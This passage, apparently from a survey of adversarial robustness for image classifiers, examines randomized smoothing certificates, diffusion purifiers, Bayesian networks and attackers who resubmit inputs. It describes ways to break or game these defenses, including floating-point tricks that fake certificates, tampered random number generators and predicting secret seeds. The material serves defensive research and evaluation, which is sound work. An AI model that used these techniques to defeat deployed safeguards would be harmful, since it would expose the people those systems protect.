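The number of samples limits the radius, however good f is. Even if all n copies get the same label, the strongest available lower bound on q is p = α^(1/n), because a smaller q would produce a unanimous result with probability below α. For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, p is 0.99993 and R is 3.81σ. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous copies, and a million give only 4.35σ.

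Graphs of certified accuracy therefore drop abruptly to zero. In one set of CIFAR-10 results with σ = 0.5, 17% of images were certified at radius 1.5 and none at radius 2.0. The cap in this experiment is 1.91, so the drop to zero reflects the sample size, not a sudden weakness of the network.

### What the 99.9% refers to

A certificate computed this way involves two probabilities, and readers often confuse them.

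| | Vote share q | Failure rate α |
|---|---|---|
| Random event | f gives one noisy copy the top label | the certification sample is misleading |
| When it happens | at every noisy copy | once, before any attack |
| Who controls it | the designer, through σ and training | the evaluator |
| What depends on it | the size of the radius | whether the radius is true |

In "certified with 99.9% confidence", the 99.9% refers to the random sampling done during certification, not to the share of attacks that fail. If the certificate is true, every attack on g within the radius fails, however many the attacker tries. If it is false, some input within the radius may change the label, and that input works every time, because the attacker's attempts involve no new randomness. Lecuyer and colleagues make the same point about PixelDP, whose bound on the scores has no failure probability of its own. All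 the uncertainty comes from estimating the scores with samples.

The failure probability α adds up across a test set. With α = 0.001, 10,000 images yield at most ten false certificates on average. An evaluator who wants 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 are true can set α to one in ten million for each image. This shrinks the radius only slightly, from 0.641 to 0.635 in the example with σ = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy changes little with α.

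Errors in the statistics can make the real failure rate higher than the stated one. With many labels, a better radius uses an upper bound on the runner-up's share as well:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ).

If σ = 1, p₁ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.25, this gives a radius of 0.27, while the simpler formula certifies nothing because 0.45 is below one half. But both bounds have to hold at once, so α must be split between them. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that earlier methods split it incorrectly.

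Another mistake is to watch the count grow and stop when the bound looks good. An ordinary confidence bound is valid only for a sample size chosen beforehand, so stopping this way raises the failure rate above α. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) solves this with confidence sequences, bounds that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously and so let the evaluator stop early on easy images.

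### The classifier that users meet

Users query a sampling procedure, which Cohen and colleagues call PREDICT, rather than g itself. It runs f on n noisy copies of the input and tests whether the leading label is ahead of the runner-up by more than chance would explain. If so, it returns the leading label, and otherwise it abstains. For any input, including one the attacker has chosen, each call returns a label other than g's with probability at most α. This α is separate from the one used in certification, so a defender should state both.

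The abstention rule preserves the guarantee when an attacker pushes the vote close to a tie. In the running example, the top label may get only 50.9% of the noisy copies of an x' at distance 0.63. A plain majority vote over 100 copies would then be wrong about 40% of the time. With two labels and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns a label only if at least 67 of the 100 copies agree, so it nearly always abstains.

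An attacker can therefore force abstentions inside the certified radius, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top label keeps a clear margin. In the example, f's votes guarantee an answer at least 99% of the time only up to a distance of about 0.27 when n is 100, and up to 0.61 when n is 10,000. The certificate of 0.64 covers only wrong labels, so a defender who also promises answers needs one of the smaller radii.

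Abstentions are much less common on ordinary images. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of calls, as it does for any randomized classifier, so even a small α gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep retrying against a sampled vote.

A certificate computed on a live input, unlike one computed on a test image, can show that an attacker has not changed the result. The operator sees only x', which the attacker may already have altered. But if CERTIFY returns a radius around x' larger than the attacker's budget, the original x lies inside that radius, and g gives it the same label. Lecuyer and colleagues suggest acting only on such predictions and passing the rest to a person. Neither kind of certificate proves that the label is correct, since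 g may also have been wrong about x. Certified accuracy therefore counts a test image only if g labels it correctly and its radius is large enough.

Live certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, but 0.15 seconds to predict its label from 100 noisy copies.

### When rounding breaks the proof

The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, exploited this with a classifier f that takes a single number, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals the input. In exact arithmetic, f always returns 1. On a computer, it returns 1 for numbers made by adding noise to 210/255, but for only 46% of those made by adding noise to 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the standard procedure certifies label 1 within 1.9 of 210/255, even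 though 0 is only 0.82 away and gets the other label.

The trick extends to images. Voráček and Hein prove that a classifier can have 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sorted into two groups, even though every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The proof of the radius requires the noise distributions around x and x' to overlap. But rounding leaves a faint trace of the original value in each noisy pixel value. Across thousands of values, these traces almost always identify the image, so the votes at x carry almost no information about the votes at x'.

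This mainly helps people who want to cheat. Voráček and Hein imagine a company hiding such a component inside a normal classifier so that it acts only near the images a certification agency will test, much as car makers programmed diesel engines to detect emissions tests. They found no substantial errors in the certificates of the ordinary networks they checked, though they add that this doesn't prove there are none.

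Their repair removes the trace by avoiding floating-point addition. It rounds each noisy pixel value to a whole grey level, and uses random integers to draw the rounded values directly from a table of exact probabilities. At σ = 0.5, the old and new procedures both certify 50.2% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5. The new one takes 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82 if the evaluator draws one set of noise and reuses it for every image. With fresh noise for each image, it takes 31.70 seconds. Reusing noise keeps the failure probability for each image at most α, but one unlucky set could invalidate many certificates at once.

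The statistics also require that the base classifier have no memory and that the noise be truly Gaussian. Voráček and Hein give the example of an f that answers 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards, which would be certified for label 0 and then violate the certificate. Someone who tampers with the random number generator can make the noise non-Gaussian. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) studies this kind of attack.

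Deterministic certificates have rounding problems as well. A linear classifier with two labels has an exact radius, the distance from x to its boundary, but a computer may round that distance up. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched the floating-point numbers next to a point just inside the computed radius. More than half of the random linear classifiers they tried had label changes that the certificate ruled out, as did up to 15% of inputs to a small neural network that a leading verification program had checked. Those rates apply when the software that measures the perturbation may also round. The attack still works, but less often, when the perturbation's true size must fit inside the radius.

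Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not a sound fix, because the rounding error grows with the number of features and operations. Jin and colleagues still found violations after reducing the radius by 0.1. They recommend computing the radius with interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit at every step and rounds both outward, and then reporting the lower limit.

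### How much a certificate covers

Cohen and colleagues reported the following results for ImageNet, choosing the best σ for each radius. The last column, calculated from the radius, gives the largest amount by which all 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture can change at once with the picture sure to stay inside the ball.

| Certified radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Change to every value, in steps of 1/255 |
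|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 0.66 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 2.0 |

A common budget for attacks on ImageNet is 4/255 per value, twice what the largest radius in the table covers. The certificates hold against every attack, but over a much smaller perturbation set than the empirical claims in earlier sections. Obtaining them also lowers ordinary accuracy. Comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under PGD is meaningless unless the report gives both perturbation sets.

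### Faster certificates and certificates without sampling

Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images with 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026). *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then corrects its predictions against a calibration set. This correction, known as conformal calibration, gives a guarantee with high probability. Such guarantees generally assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set, which is reasonable for a test set but not for a live input that an attacker has chosen. The resulting claim therefore has to name the choice of inputs as a further source of chance.

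*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula. It treats the network as linear near each input and calculates how the noise would pass through. On CIFAR-10, when the budget limits the sum of all changes, it reports certified accuracy of 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in the same comparison. However, the smoothing proof needs a lower bound on the real network's vote share, and a share calculated for a linear approximation is such a bound only if the approximation's error is also bounded. Until someone checks that step, the numbers should not count as certified in the sense used here.

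Sampling becomes unnecessary when the noise has few enough outcomes. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) includes a version without sampling for graph neural networks, which label a node in a network using information from its neighbours. The noise deletes all but a fixed number of the nodes nearby. If there are 12 nodes and 3 remain, there are only 220 patterns. Many of these give the base classifier the same information, so the method groups them and runs the base classifier once per group. The resulting certificate is exact, with no α, and the classifier never abstains. In 2021, Levine and Feizi proposed a deterministic form of smoothing for attacks limited by the sum of all changes.

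Other researchers drop the noise altogether and limit how fast the network's scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L · d. If the top label leads every other label by at least m, and no lead can shrink faster than L per unit of distance, the label cannot change within

R = m / L.

Smoothing is a special case of this. Cohen and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹ of a label's vote share has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, and the smoothing radius follows directly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that smoothing has to estimate the share, whereas a network with a known Lipschitz constant yields its certificate in a single run.

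Most standard networks without attention layers have a Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Voráček and Hein estimate that multiplying the limits for each layer of a typical deep network gives a bound between 10^30 and 10^130, which makes the radius practically zero. Designers instead build networks whose constant is 1 by construction. This restricts what the networks can learn, and for years it kept them small. As late as 2019, Cohen and colleagues described smoothing as the only certified defense that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet images.

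*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, and reports up to 8% higher certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks at a Euclidean budget of 1. The comparison is with other deterministic methods, so it doesn't settle whether Lipschitz networks now beat randomized smoothing at that budget. A defender who uses such a network can leave the failure probability α and abstentions out of the claim, and only has to control rounding errors.

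## Whether the attacker knows the random draw

A certificate for a smoothed classifier holds regardless of what the attacker knows, because that classifier has no random draw to hide. A purifier that adds new noise to every image does have a random draw, and revealing it to the attacker greatly lowers measured accuracy. Testing with the draw revealed estimates the known-draw risk, and testing with it kept secret estimates the fresh-draw risk. Researchers agree that the two tests give different numbers for diffusion purifiers, but disagree about whether the difference is protection or only shows that the secret-draw attack missed inputs it could have found.

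### What there is to know

In a diffusion purifier the draw r has many parts. The system first mixes the image x with one random image,

x_noisy = a · x + b · n₀,

where n₀ is Gaussian noise and the fixed numbers a and b set its strength. It then denoises in 100 steps, each of which subtracts the noise that the network predicts and adds a little new noise. For a CIFAR-10 image, r contains roughly 300,000 random numbers.

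Liu and colleagues gave attackers different parts of the random draw r. Every attacker knew the weights and the distribution of the noise, and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The purifier's accuracy without an attack was 85.94%.

| What the attacker knew about the draw | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.27% |
| The starting noise | 45.41% |
| The noise added while denoising | 35.25% |
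| All of it | 16.80% |

The last figure comes from a purifier that follows DiffPure's design but uses a smaller diffusion model. DiffPure's own model kept 55.96% under the same secret-draw attack.

Revealing the starting noise to the attacker reduced robustness by 1.9 points and revealing the denoising noise reduced it by 12.0, but revealing both reduced it by 30.5, more than twice the sum. To target a perturbation precisely, the attacker has to predict the image that reaches the classifier, and either source of noise alone makes that image uncertain. Yuezhang and Wei found that the noise in their purifier caused about 170 times as much variation in the output as random perturbations the same size as the attacker's did.

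A second purifier confirms this explanation. It uses a denoising method called DDIM, which adds no noise after the start, so the starting noise is its only source of randomness. Its accuracy under attack was 42.19% when that noise was secret, but Liu and colleagues found that it lost nearly all its robustness when the noise was revealed. By contrast, revealing the starting noise lowered the first purifier's accuracy by less than two points. A claim about a partly informed attacker therefore has to list every source of randomness and identify the ones the attacker sees.

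Liu and colleagues argue that the usual white-box test is not fully white-box, because a purifier's output depends on both the input x and the random draw r, and the test hides r from the attacker. But hiding r is fair if the system really draws it after the attacker chooses x', because r, unlike the weights, does not exist yet when the attacker makes that choice.

### Splitting measured accuracy in two

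Yuezhang and Wei turn the comparison into an equation:

accuracy under attack = accuracy when the attacker knows the draw + randomness residual.

The first term on the right is their "bona fide" robustness, and the residual is the part they attribute to gradient masking. For their CIFAR-10 purifier under EOT, the equation reads 59.3 = 23.7 + 35.6. On ImageNet, under BPDA with averaging, it reads 59.0 = 29.5 + 29.5. (The ImageNet tests used only 200 images, and full gradients would have taken too much compute.)

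The equation is true by definition, since the residual is whatever remains after the subtraction. It would also hold for an attacker who did nothing. Submitting the clean images leaves 86.0% accuracy, which splits into 23.7 and a residual of 62.3, and nobody would blame that residual on masked gradients. To interpret a residual, one has to compare both attacks with the best possible ones:

measured residual = matching penny gap + shortfall of the secret-draw attack − shortfall of the known-draw attack.

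The matching penny gap is the true difference between the risk when the attacker knows the random draw and the risk when the classifier makes a fresh draw. This gap is protection as long as the draw stays secret. A shortfall is the accuracy that a better attack of the same kind would have removed, and only the shortfall of a secret-draw attack is gradient masking.

The secret-draw shortfall has been large in some tests. Two teams attacked purifiers that used the same kind of diffusion model, amount of noise and classifier design, on about a thousand CIFAR-10 images.

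| Test | Secret-draw accuracy | Known-draw accuracy | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuezhang and Wei, 40 steps, 1 draw per step | 71.9% | 23.7% | 48.2 |
| Yuezhang and Wei, 40 steps, 15 draws | 59.3% | 23.7% | 35.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, 20 steps, 10 draws | 47.27% | 16.80% | 30.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, 200 steps, 20 draws | 41.02% | 16.80% | 24.2 |

Half of the original residual has gone, and the purifier hardly changed. The step size probably explains part of the difference between the teams. Yuezhang and Wei moved each pixel value by a thirtieth of the budget per step, so their 40 steps could cover at most 1.3 times the budget. The pixel value in the earlier example, whose gradient has the right sign on 60% of draws, would move about 0.27 of the budget in the right direction with one draw per step and about 0.77 with 15. Small steps are enough when the attacker knows the draw, because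 they all go the same way, but when the draw is secret they don't reach the edge of the budget. Liu and colleagues moved a quarter of the budget per step, so their 20 steps could cover up to five times the budget.

The last row does not determine the size of the gap either. Both accuracies are upper bounds, so the true fresh-draw accuracy could be anywhere below 41.02%, and the true gap could be anywhere from zero to 41 points. The known-draw attack might also improve, which would increase the measured residual again.

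### Is EOT only a transfer attack?

Yuezhang and Wei treat the residual as masking because they regard EOT as a transfer attack. Transfer attacks overstate robustness when a better-informed attacker could attack the target network directly. If the system draws r after receiving x', no such attacker exists, and the fair comparison is with the best input anyone could choose before the draw.

They call EOT's correlation of 0.17 with the best perturbation for the draw in use far from optimal, taking 1 as the optimum. But perturbations made for two different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08, and this limits what an attacker without the draw can reach. Scale the best perturbation for each draw to length 1 and call it v(r). If two of them have an average correlation of ρ, the average of all the v(r) is a vector of length √ρ. The average correlation of any fixed direction u with the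 v(r) is the product of u with that vector, so

average correlation of u with v(r) ≤ √ρ = √0.082 ≈ 0.29.

No input chosen before the draw can do better than 0.29 on average, and EOT reached 0.17. It fell short, but of 0.29.

Yuezhang and Wei write that EOT resembles a transfer between draws more than it resembles the true gradient attack. That is true by correlation, but EOT cut accuracy by 26.7 points, about three times the 8.4-point drop from perturbations made for one draw and scored on another.

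They also offer a geometric model to help estimate the gap. In this model, an input fools the classifier when its component along one harmful direction exceeds a threshold γ, so the successful directions form a cap on the sphere of perturbations. They tested the model on 1,000 images, without a purifier, by gradually turning a random perturbation toward the adversarial one. Accuracy fell abruptly on most images, as expected at the edge of a cap.

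Suppose that each draw of a purifier has its own cap and that the harmful directions are perpendicular. An attacker with a budget of length ε who wants to fool k draws at once has to divide the budget among k directions, which leaves ε/√k for each. The attack works if

ε/√k > γ, or k < (ε/γ)².

If γ is half the budget, one input can fool three perpendicular draws comfortably, and a fourth only by using the whole budget. Against infinitely many such draws, it would achieve almost nothing, and the residual would be nearly all protection. The real directions are not quite perpendicular, but their average correlation is at most 0.29, so an input chosen before the draw should fool a typical draw only if an attacker who knew the draw could have fooled it with 29% of the budget.

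This favors the defenders who keep randomness, but it rests on a simplified model. Yuezhang and Wei found that real attacks exploit the curvature of the boundary, which the model leaves out. A draw may also have several caps, and an input in a different cap from the one PGD finds would succeed despite its low correlation with the input PGD finds. Their plot of residual against correlation has no real attacks at correlations between 0.2 and 1, so it doesn't show accuracy in the range where a better secret-draw attack would fall.

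### An experiment that could decide

The tests so far stand at two extremes, one known draw and endlessly many unknown ones. An experiment could connect them. Give the attacker n known draws but require a single x' for all of them, and define

R_n is the average, over sets of n draws, of the largest share of the n draws that any single x' in B(x) fools.

With n = 1 this is the known-draw risk. As n grows, it never rises and approaches the fresh-draw risk. For the three classifiers from the first section, each fooled by a different input, R₁ is 1, R₂ is 2/3, R₃ is about 0.63, and the limit is 1/3.

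An evaluator would run it on images that the known-draw attack defeats and the secret-draw attack does not:

1. Fix n draws, with n increasing from 1 to a few hundred.
2. Search for one x' that fools as many of the n draws as possible, using many steps and restarts, and counting wrong labels as well as loss.
3. Record the share of the n draws that x' fools.
4. Score the same x' on several thousand new draws.

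If the share on new draws is high, the earlier attack missed inputs that work across draws, and the residual for those images was masking. If the share on the n fixed draws drops quickly as n grows, even under a strong search, the draws probably have different weak spots and the residual is protection. The first result is stronger evidence because the new-draw score proves a lower limit on the fresh-draw risk, while a search can always fail because it was poor.

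Liu and colleagues came close to the full experiment when they tested 128 known sets of noise, but they took only one gradient step and measured loss. They also found that as the number of draws per step grows, EOT's direction moves closer to the known-draw direction and accuracy falls, with both trends slowing down. The full experiment is feasible on CIFAR-10, since 256 draws, 200 steps and 100 images need about 5.1 million gradients, and their strongest CIFAR-10 attack used about 4.1 million on 1,024 images. It would be harder on ImageNet, where the stronger attack took about seven days on eight graphics processors. That attack lowered accuracy from 46.92% to 35.31%, so the weaker one was far from converged.

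When the attacker may make larger changes, some inputs seem to fool the classifier across draws. *TARO* (2026) reports that the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak*, averaging over 20 draws, reduced a DiffPure-style purifier's accuracy to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, Liu and colleagues measured 62.50% for a purifier built on the same family of diffusion models. If the 0.0% comes from fresh draws, nearly every image had a perturbation that fooled nearly every draw, which leaves no gap. The gap therefore depends on the perturbation set, and a defender who measured it at 8/255 cannot assume that it exists for other sets.

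### When the draw stops being secret

Even a real gap protects the system only while nobody can predict r. An attacker who knows the seed can predict r, because a pseudorandom generator computes all 300,000 numbers from that short starting value. Yuezhang and Wei compute the seed for each step from a base seed, the image's position in the test set and the step number, using a formula they publish. This is good practice in an experiment because others can repeat it. If a live service did the same, an attacker who guessed the base seed and counted requests would know every draw in advance.

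Logs cause a similar problem because operators record seeds to reproduce strange results. If one seed covers a whole session, the log entry reveals all the later draws in that session.

Generators can also leak without the seed. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* explains that the most popular ones build on the rule

X_next = (a · X_now + c) mod m,

where a, c and m are public constants. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, a generator that shows the value 7 must continue with 6, 1, 8 and 11. Real generators use far larger numbers and scramble them. NumPy's default keeps a 128-bit state and outputs 64 scrambled bits at a time. PyTorch passes a counter through a cipher whose designers deliberately weakened it for speed. Both aim at good statistics, whereas a secret draw needs outputs that an opponent cannot predict. A purifier exposes little through its labels, but another part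 of the same program might print numbers from the same generator. Researchers have also recovered information about random samples from how long the sampler takes to run.

Someone may even build a weakness into the random number generator on purpose. The US National Security Agency pushed to get a generator called Dual EC DRBG into an official standard. Cryptographers doubted its soundness by 2005, but the security company RSA still made it the default in one of its libraries. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 confirmed a program to plant such weaknesses. An operator who relies on keeping the draw secret should use a cryptographic generator, which typically mixes in hardware randomness so that both sources have to fail before an opponent can predict the output. The operator should also make the draw after the input arrives.

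An attacker who controls the random number generator can do damage without predicting its output. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* describes such attacks on randomized smoothing, whose certificates require the noise to be Gaussian but not secret. When NumPy turns a 64-bit random integer into a Gaussian number, one bit determines the sign. One of the attacks sets some of these sign bits to zero. The noise then leans toward positive values, so the classifier is sampled on only part of the neighborhood around the image, and its vote share no longer supports the certified radius.

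The experiment certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies each, and compared radii where the honest and manipulated systems gave the same label. With every sign positive, 18% of the radii more than doubled, and the largest increase was 81-fold. That increase started from a radius below 0.01, since no radius can exceed about 0.80 at these settings. The doubled radii matter more, because Cohen and colleagues found adversarial examples at twice the certified radius for about half of the ImageNet images they attacked.

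The generator with the hidden attack passed NIST's standard suite of randomness tests at its default settings, according to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*. The strongest version should fail a long test, though. If one bit in every 64 is always zero, a million bits contain about 7,800 too few ones, nearly 16 standard deviations below the expected count. Noise with the same all-positive distribution also lowered the number of correctly classified images from 374 to 314, which an operator with a baseline from an untampered generator would notice. Milder versions change fewer bits, yet one of them still more than doubled 5% of the radii. The version with the largest effect is probably not the hardest to detect, but an operator who checks neither the bits nor the shape of the noise would miss both the strong and the mild versions.

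### Bayesian neural networks

Training a Bayesian neural network produces a probability distribution over weights instead of one value for each weight. The draw r is a set of weights sampled from this distribution, which gives a complete network. Predictions usually average the scores of many sampled networks.

Wicker and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), propose claiming the probability that a sampled network is safe on a whole region of inputs. If the region is B(x) and a safe network is one that gives the right label everywhere in it, this is

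Pr_r( f(x'; r) = y for every x' in B(x) ) = 1 − known-draw risk at x.

The "for every" is inside the probability, so this is the strict version of a randomized claim. A system that samples one network per prediction and has a safety of 0.9 is right at least 90% of the time, even if the attacker reads the sampled network's weights before choosing x'.

The averaged prediction can be wrong even when the safety is high. Suppose there are two labels, 99% of the sampled networks give the true one a score of 0.501 throughout B(x), and at some x' the other 1% give it a score of 0. The safety is 0.99, but the average score at x' is 0.496, so the averaged prediction is wrong. A defender can repair the claim by counting a network as safe only if it scores the true label at 0.6 or more throughout B(x). Any safety above 5/6 then guarantees that the averaged prediction is right too. Conversely, the three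 classifiers from the first section have a safety of 0, because each is fooled by some input, but their vote is right everywhere.

Other researchers have made the stronger claim that Bayesian networks are robust without special training. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) trace part of this claim to a theorem by Carbone and colleagues and by Bortolussi and colleagues, which shows that with unlimited data, the gradient of the averaged prediction vanishes at the data points. Feng and colleagues accept the theorem. But a zero gradient at x only leaves an attack without a starting direction, and does not limit the loss at other points in B(x). The 2018 defenses also denied attackers useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples.

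Feng and colleagues found implementation errors in the published code behind several such claims. After they fixed them, the evidence of robustness disappeared. They then trained their own networks on small image datasets with four methods of estimating the weight distribution. One was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate method available, which works only for networks of up to a few hundred thousand weights. Simple PGD attacks succeeded against all four. Poor approximation of the distribution therefore cannot fully explain the vulnerability, at least for small networks.

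These attacks did not require knowledge of the random draw. They followed the gradient of the loss of the average score, whereas the EOT of Athalye and colleagues averages the loss itself. The loss of the average score is the right target for a system that averages its networks' scores, and Feng and colleagues note that averaging gradients gives a weaker attack under the usual losses. A successful attack of this kind also limits probabilistic safety. If it pushes the average score of the true label down to 0.1, at most 20% of the sampled networks can still give that label a score of 0.5 or more. The draws would often be hard to keep secret anyway. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is too slow to run for each prediction, so a system has to store its sampled networks, and anyone who steals the weights has all the draws.

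Bayesian networks also claim a second line of defense, which is to refuse inputs on which the sampled networks disagree. The system computes

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the single networks + disagreement between them,

and rejects an input when the total is too high. This works only if adversarial examples split the networks. Feng and colleagues found that detection failed even against attacks designed only to cause a wrong label, which suggests that the sampled networks mostly made the same mistake with confidence. If so, the gap between known-draw and fresh-draw risk was small, as it was for the defenses that EOT broke in 2018. They could also attack in the opposite direction, perturbing ordinary images so that the system rejected them as unfamiliar.

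## How many attempts the attacker gets and what counts as success

An attacker who cannot predict the random draw can still resubmit the same input until a favorable draw comes up. Lucas and colleagues call this advantage the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. Their attacker needs only one wrong label, and queries take little effort and carry no risk. The attacker sees only the returned label and never changes the input, so it has nothing to compute between attempts.

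A classifier that is right with probability p on each run withstands N independent attempts with probability p^N. With p = 0.99, this probability is 90% for ten attempts and 37% for a hundred.

### The smoothing experiment

Lucas and colleagues measured how repeated attempts affect randomized smoothing. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they classified 100,000 noisy copies, shuffled the answers and split them into groups of n, for n up to 100, the number of copies the original defense uses. The most common label in each group counted as one prediction. With n = 100, each image has 1,000 predictions, and the share that are right estimates p. For comparison, they fixed the noise so that the system always gave the same prediction for an image. For every n they tried, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one as the number of attempts grew.

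The noisy copies came from test images with no adversarial perturbation, so the experiment measures how often ordinary images fail when someone keeps resubmitting them. An attacker who first searched for an adversarial x' would do better against both versions.

The decline comes from images on which the vote is close. Suppose there are two labels and the classifier gives the right one to 60% of noisy copies. A vote over 101 copies is then wrong about 2% of the time, and a hundred attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one wrong label. If the classifier gives the right label to 90% of copies, the vote is practically never wrong, and no realistic number of attempts helps the attacker.

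The experiment also used plain votes. The abstention rule of Cohen and colleagues changes the result for the 60% image. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, the probability of a wrong label in a hundred attempts would be below one in 100,000, but the system would answer only about 9% of calls.

### Why average accuracy has no power law

The formula p^N applies to one input. Suppose that half of the test inputs have p = 1 and the other half have p = 0.8, so the average accuracy is 90%. After ten attempts, the accuracy is

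½ · 1 + ½ · 0.8^10 = 0.55.

Raising the average to the tenth power gives 0.9^10 = 0.35, which is much too low because the stronger half never fails, no matter how many attempts the attacker gets.

Because the function p^N curves upward, the average of the powers is never below the power of the average. It is also never above the average itself, since p^N ≤ p. So

(average accuracy)^N ≤ accuracy after N attempts ≤ average accuracy.

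If a classifier's average robust accuracy against one attempt is 90%, its robust accuracy after ten independent attempts can be anywhere from 35% to 90%. It is 35% if every input has a 0.9 probability of withstanding each attempt, and 90% if nine inputs in ten never fail and the tenth always does.

Running each attacked input twice narrows the range. In the example, the share of inputs that are right both times is ½ + ½ · 0.64 = 0.82. If every input had the same p, the share would be 0.81. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of p across inputs. Two runs are still weak evidence about a thousand attempts, though, because an input with p = 0.999 will almost always be right both times but will probably be wrong at least once in a thousand.

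### A fixed seed against an attacker who varies the input

Lucas and colleagues claim that a randomized classifier is always more vulnerable to a persistent attacker than a deterministic version of it. They state this as p^N ≤ q, where q is the accuracy of the fixed-seed version at an input. Their argument starts from the two versions having the same average accuracy, but the inequality is about a single input, where q is either 0 or 1. If the fixed seed picked f1 from the three classifiers in the first section, then q = 0 at input a, which fools f1, while p^N = (2/3)^N is above zero.

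The inequality does hold on average over seeds. A randomly chosen seed is right at a given input with probability p, which is at least p^N, the probability that N fresh draws are all right. A defender who picks a seed at random can therefore expect to do at least as well against resubmission as with fresh draws, but the chosen seed may be permanently wrong on some inputs.

The comparison also depends on the attacker never changing the input. Suppose the seed is fixed but secret.

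| Attacker's plan | Success with fresh draws | Success with a secret fixed seed |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a once | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Submit a ten times | 0.983 | 0.333 |
| Submit a, b and c once each | 0.704 | 1 |

With the fixed seed, resubmitting a gives the same result, so a sensible attacker tries b next. One of three different submissions must succeed. With fresh draws, each submission succeeds or fails independently, and the attacker fails all three times with probability 8/27.

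In general, the best plan against a secret fixed seed is a list of different inputs that between them cover as many seeds as possible:

fixed-seed k-attempt risk at x = max over x'_1, …, x'_k in B(x) of Pr_r( f(x'_i; r) ≠ y for at least one i ).

When the classifier uses a secret fixed seed, the attacker can list the inputs to try in advance, because every failed attempt returns the same answer, the right label. The k-attempt risk equals the fresh-draw risk at k = 1 and rises with k, but it can never exceed the known-draw risk. With fresh draws, the k-attempt risk has no such ceiling. A secret fixed seed is therefore safer in the long run if most seeds have no weak spot within the budget. If nearly every seed has one, an attacker who varies the input may break the fixed seed sooner than a classifier that uses fresh draws.

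Diffusion purifiers seem closer to the second case. With a known seed, the purifier of Yuezhang and Wei kept only 23.7% accuracy, so a secret seed could protect at most that share of images from an attacker who tried enough different inputs. The attacker could need a very large number of attempts, since perturbations transfer badly between seeds.

### One success or accumulating harm

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues acknowledge that N attempts make an attack easier whenever the correct label has a probability below 1, but they still score a classifier by its long-run average error.

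Whether the average error or the k-attempt risk is more useful depends on how attacks cause harm. If a spam filter misses 2% of manipulated messages, a spammer who sends 10,000 gets about 200 delivered. Each does roughly the same small harm, so the total damage depends on the average error, and it doesn't matter that at least one message is nearly certain to get through. An attacker trying to get a malicious program onto a company's network needs to get past the scanner only once, so the k-attempt risk is the relevant number. A low average error is little reassurance if the attacker can keep trying.

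Fixing the seed can be worse than drawing afresh when harm accumulates. Suppose an attacker makes 300 submissions against the three classifiers. With fresh draws, 100 of them succeed on average, whatever the attacker does. With a secret fixed seed, the attacker tries a, b and c in turn, fails once on average, and then repeats the input that worked, so about 299 submissions succeed. If each success does equal harm, fresh draws cut the total by about two thirds, and expected error measures this benefit.

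Many attackers fall between the two extremes because failed attempts have consequences, such as a blocked account. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability e, the fresh-draw risk, an attacker who resubmits until the first success spends c/e on average. If each attempt uses up a $5 account and e = 0.01, a success costs $500 on average. An attacker with unlimited money will eventually succeed, but the average cost still depends on e.

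The right k depends on how many attempts the deployment allows. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single evaluation underestimates the risk from resubmission, and it evaluates each input N times. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports that *DiffHammer* typically uses N = 10, based on a login page that blocks the user after ten failures. *DiffBreak* counters that filters for spam, phishing or child abuse imagery keep no record of earlier attempts, so attackers there can retry as often as they like.

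### Rules for scoring repeated runs

An evaluator who runs the classifier several times on an attacked image has to decide when the image counts as broken. The table shows how much this decision matters for an image with error probability e, assuming two labels.

| e | One draw is wrong | Any of ten draws is wrong | Majority of eleven draws is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% | below 0.001% |
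| 0.2 | 20% | 89% | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 99% | 25% |
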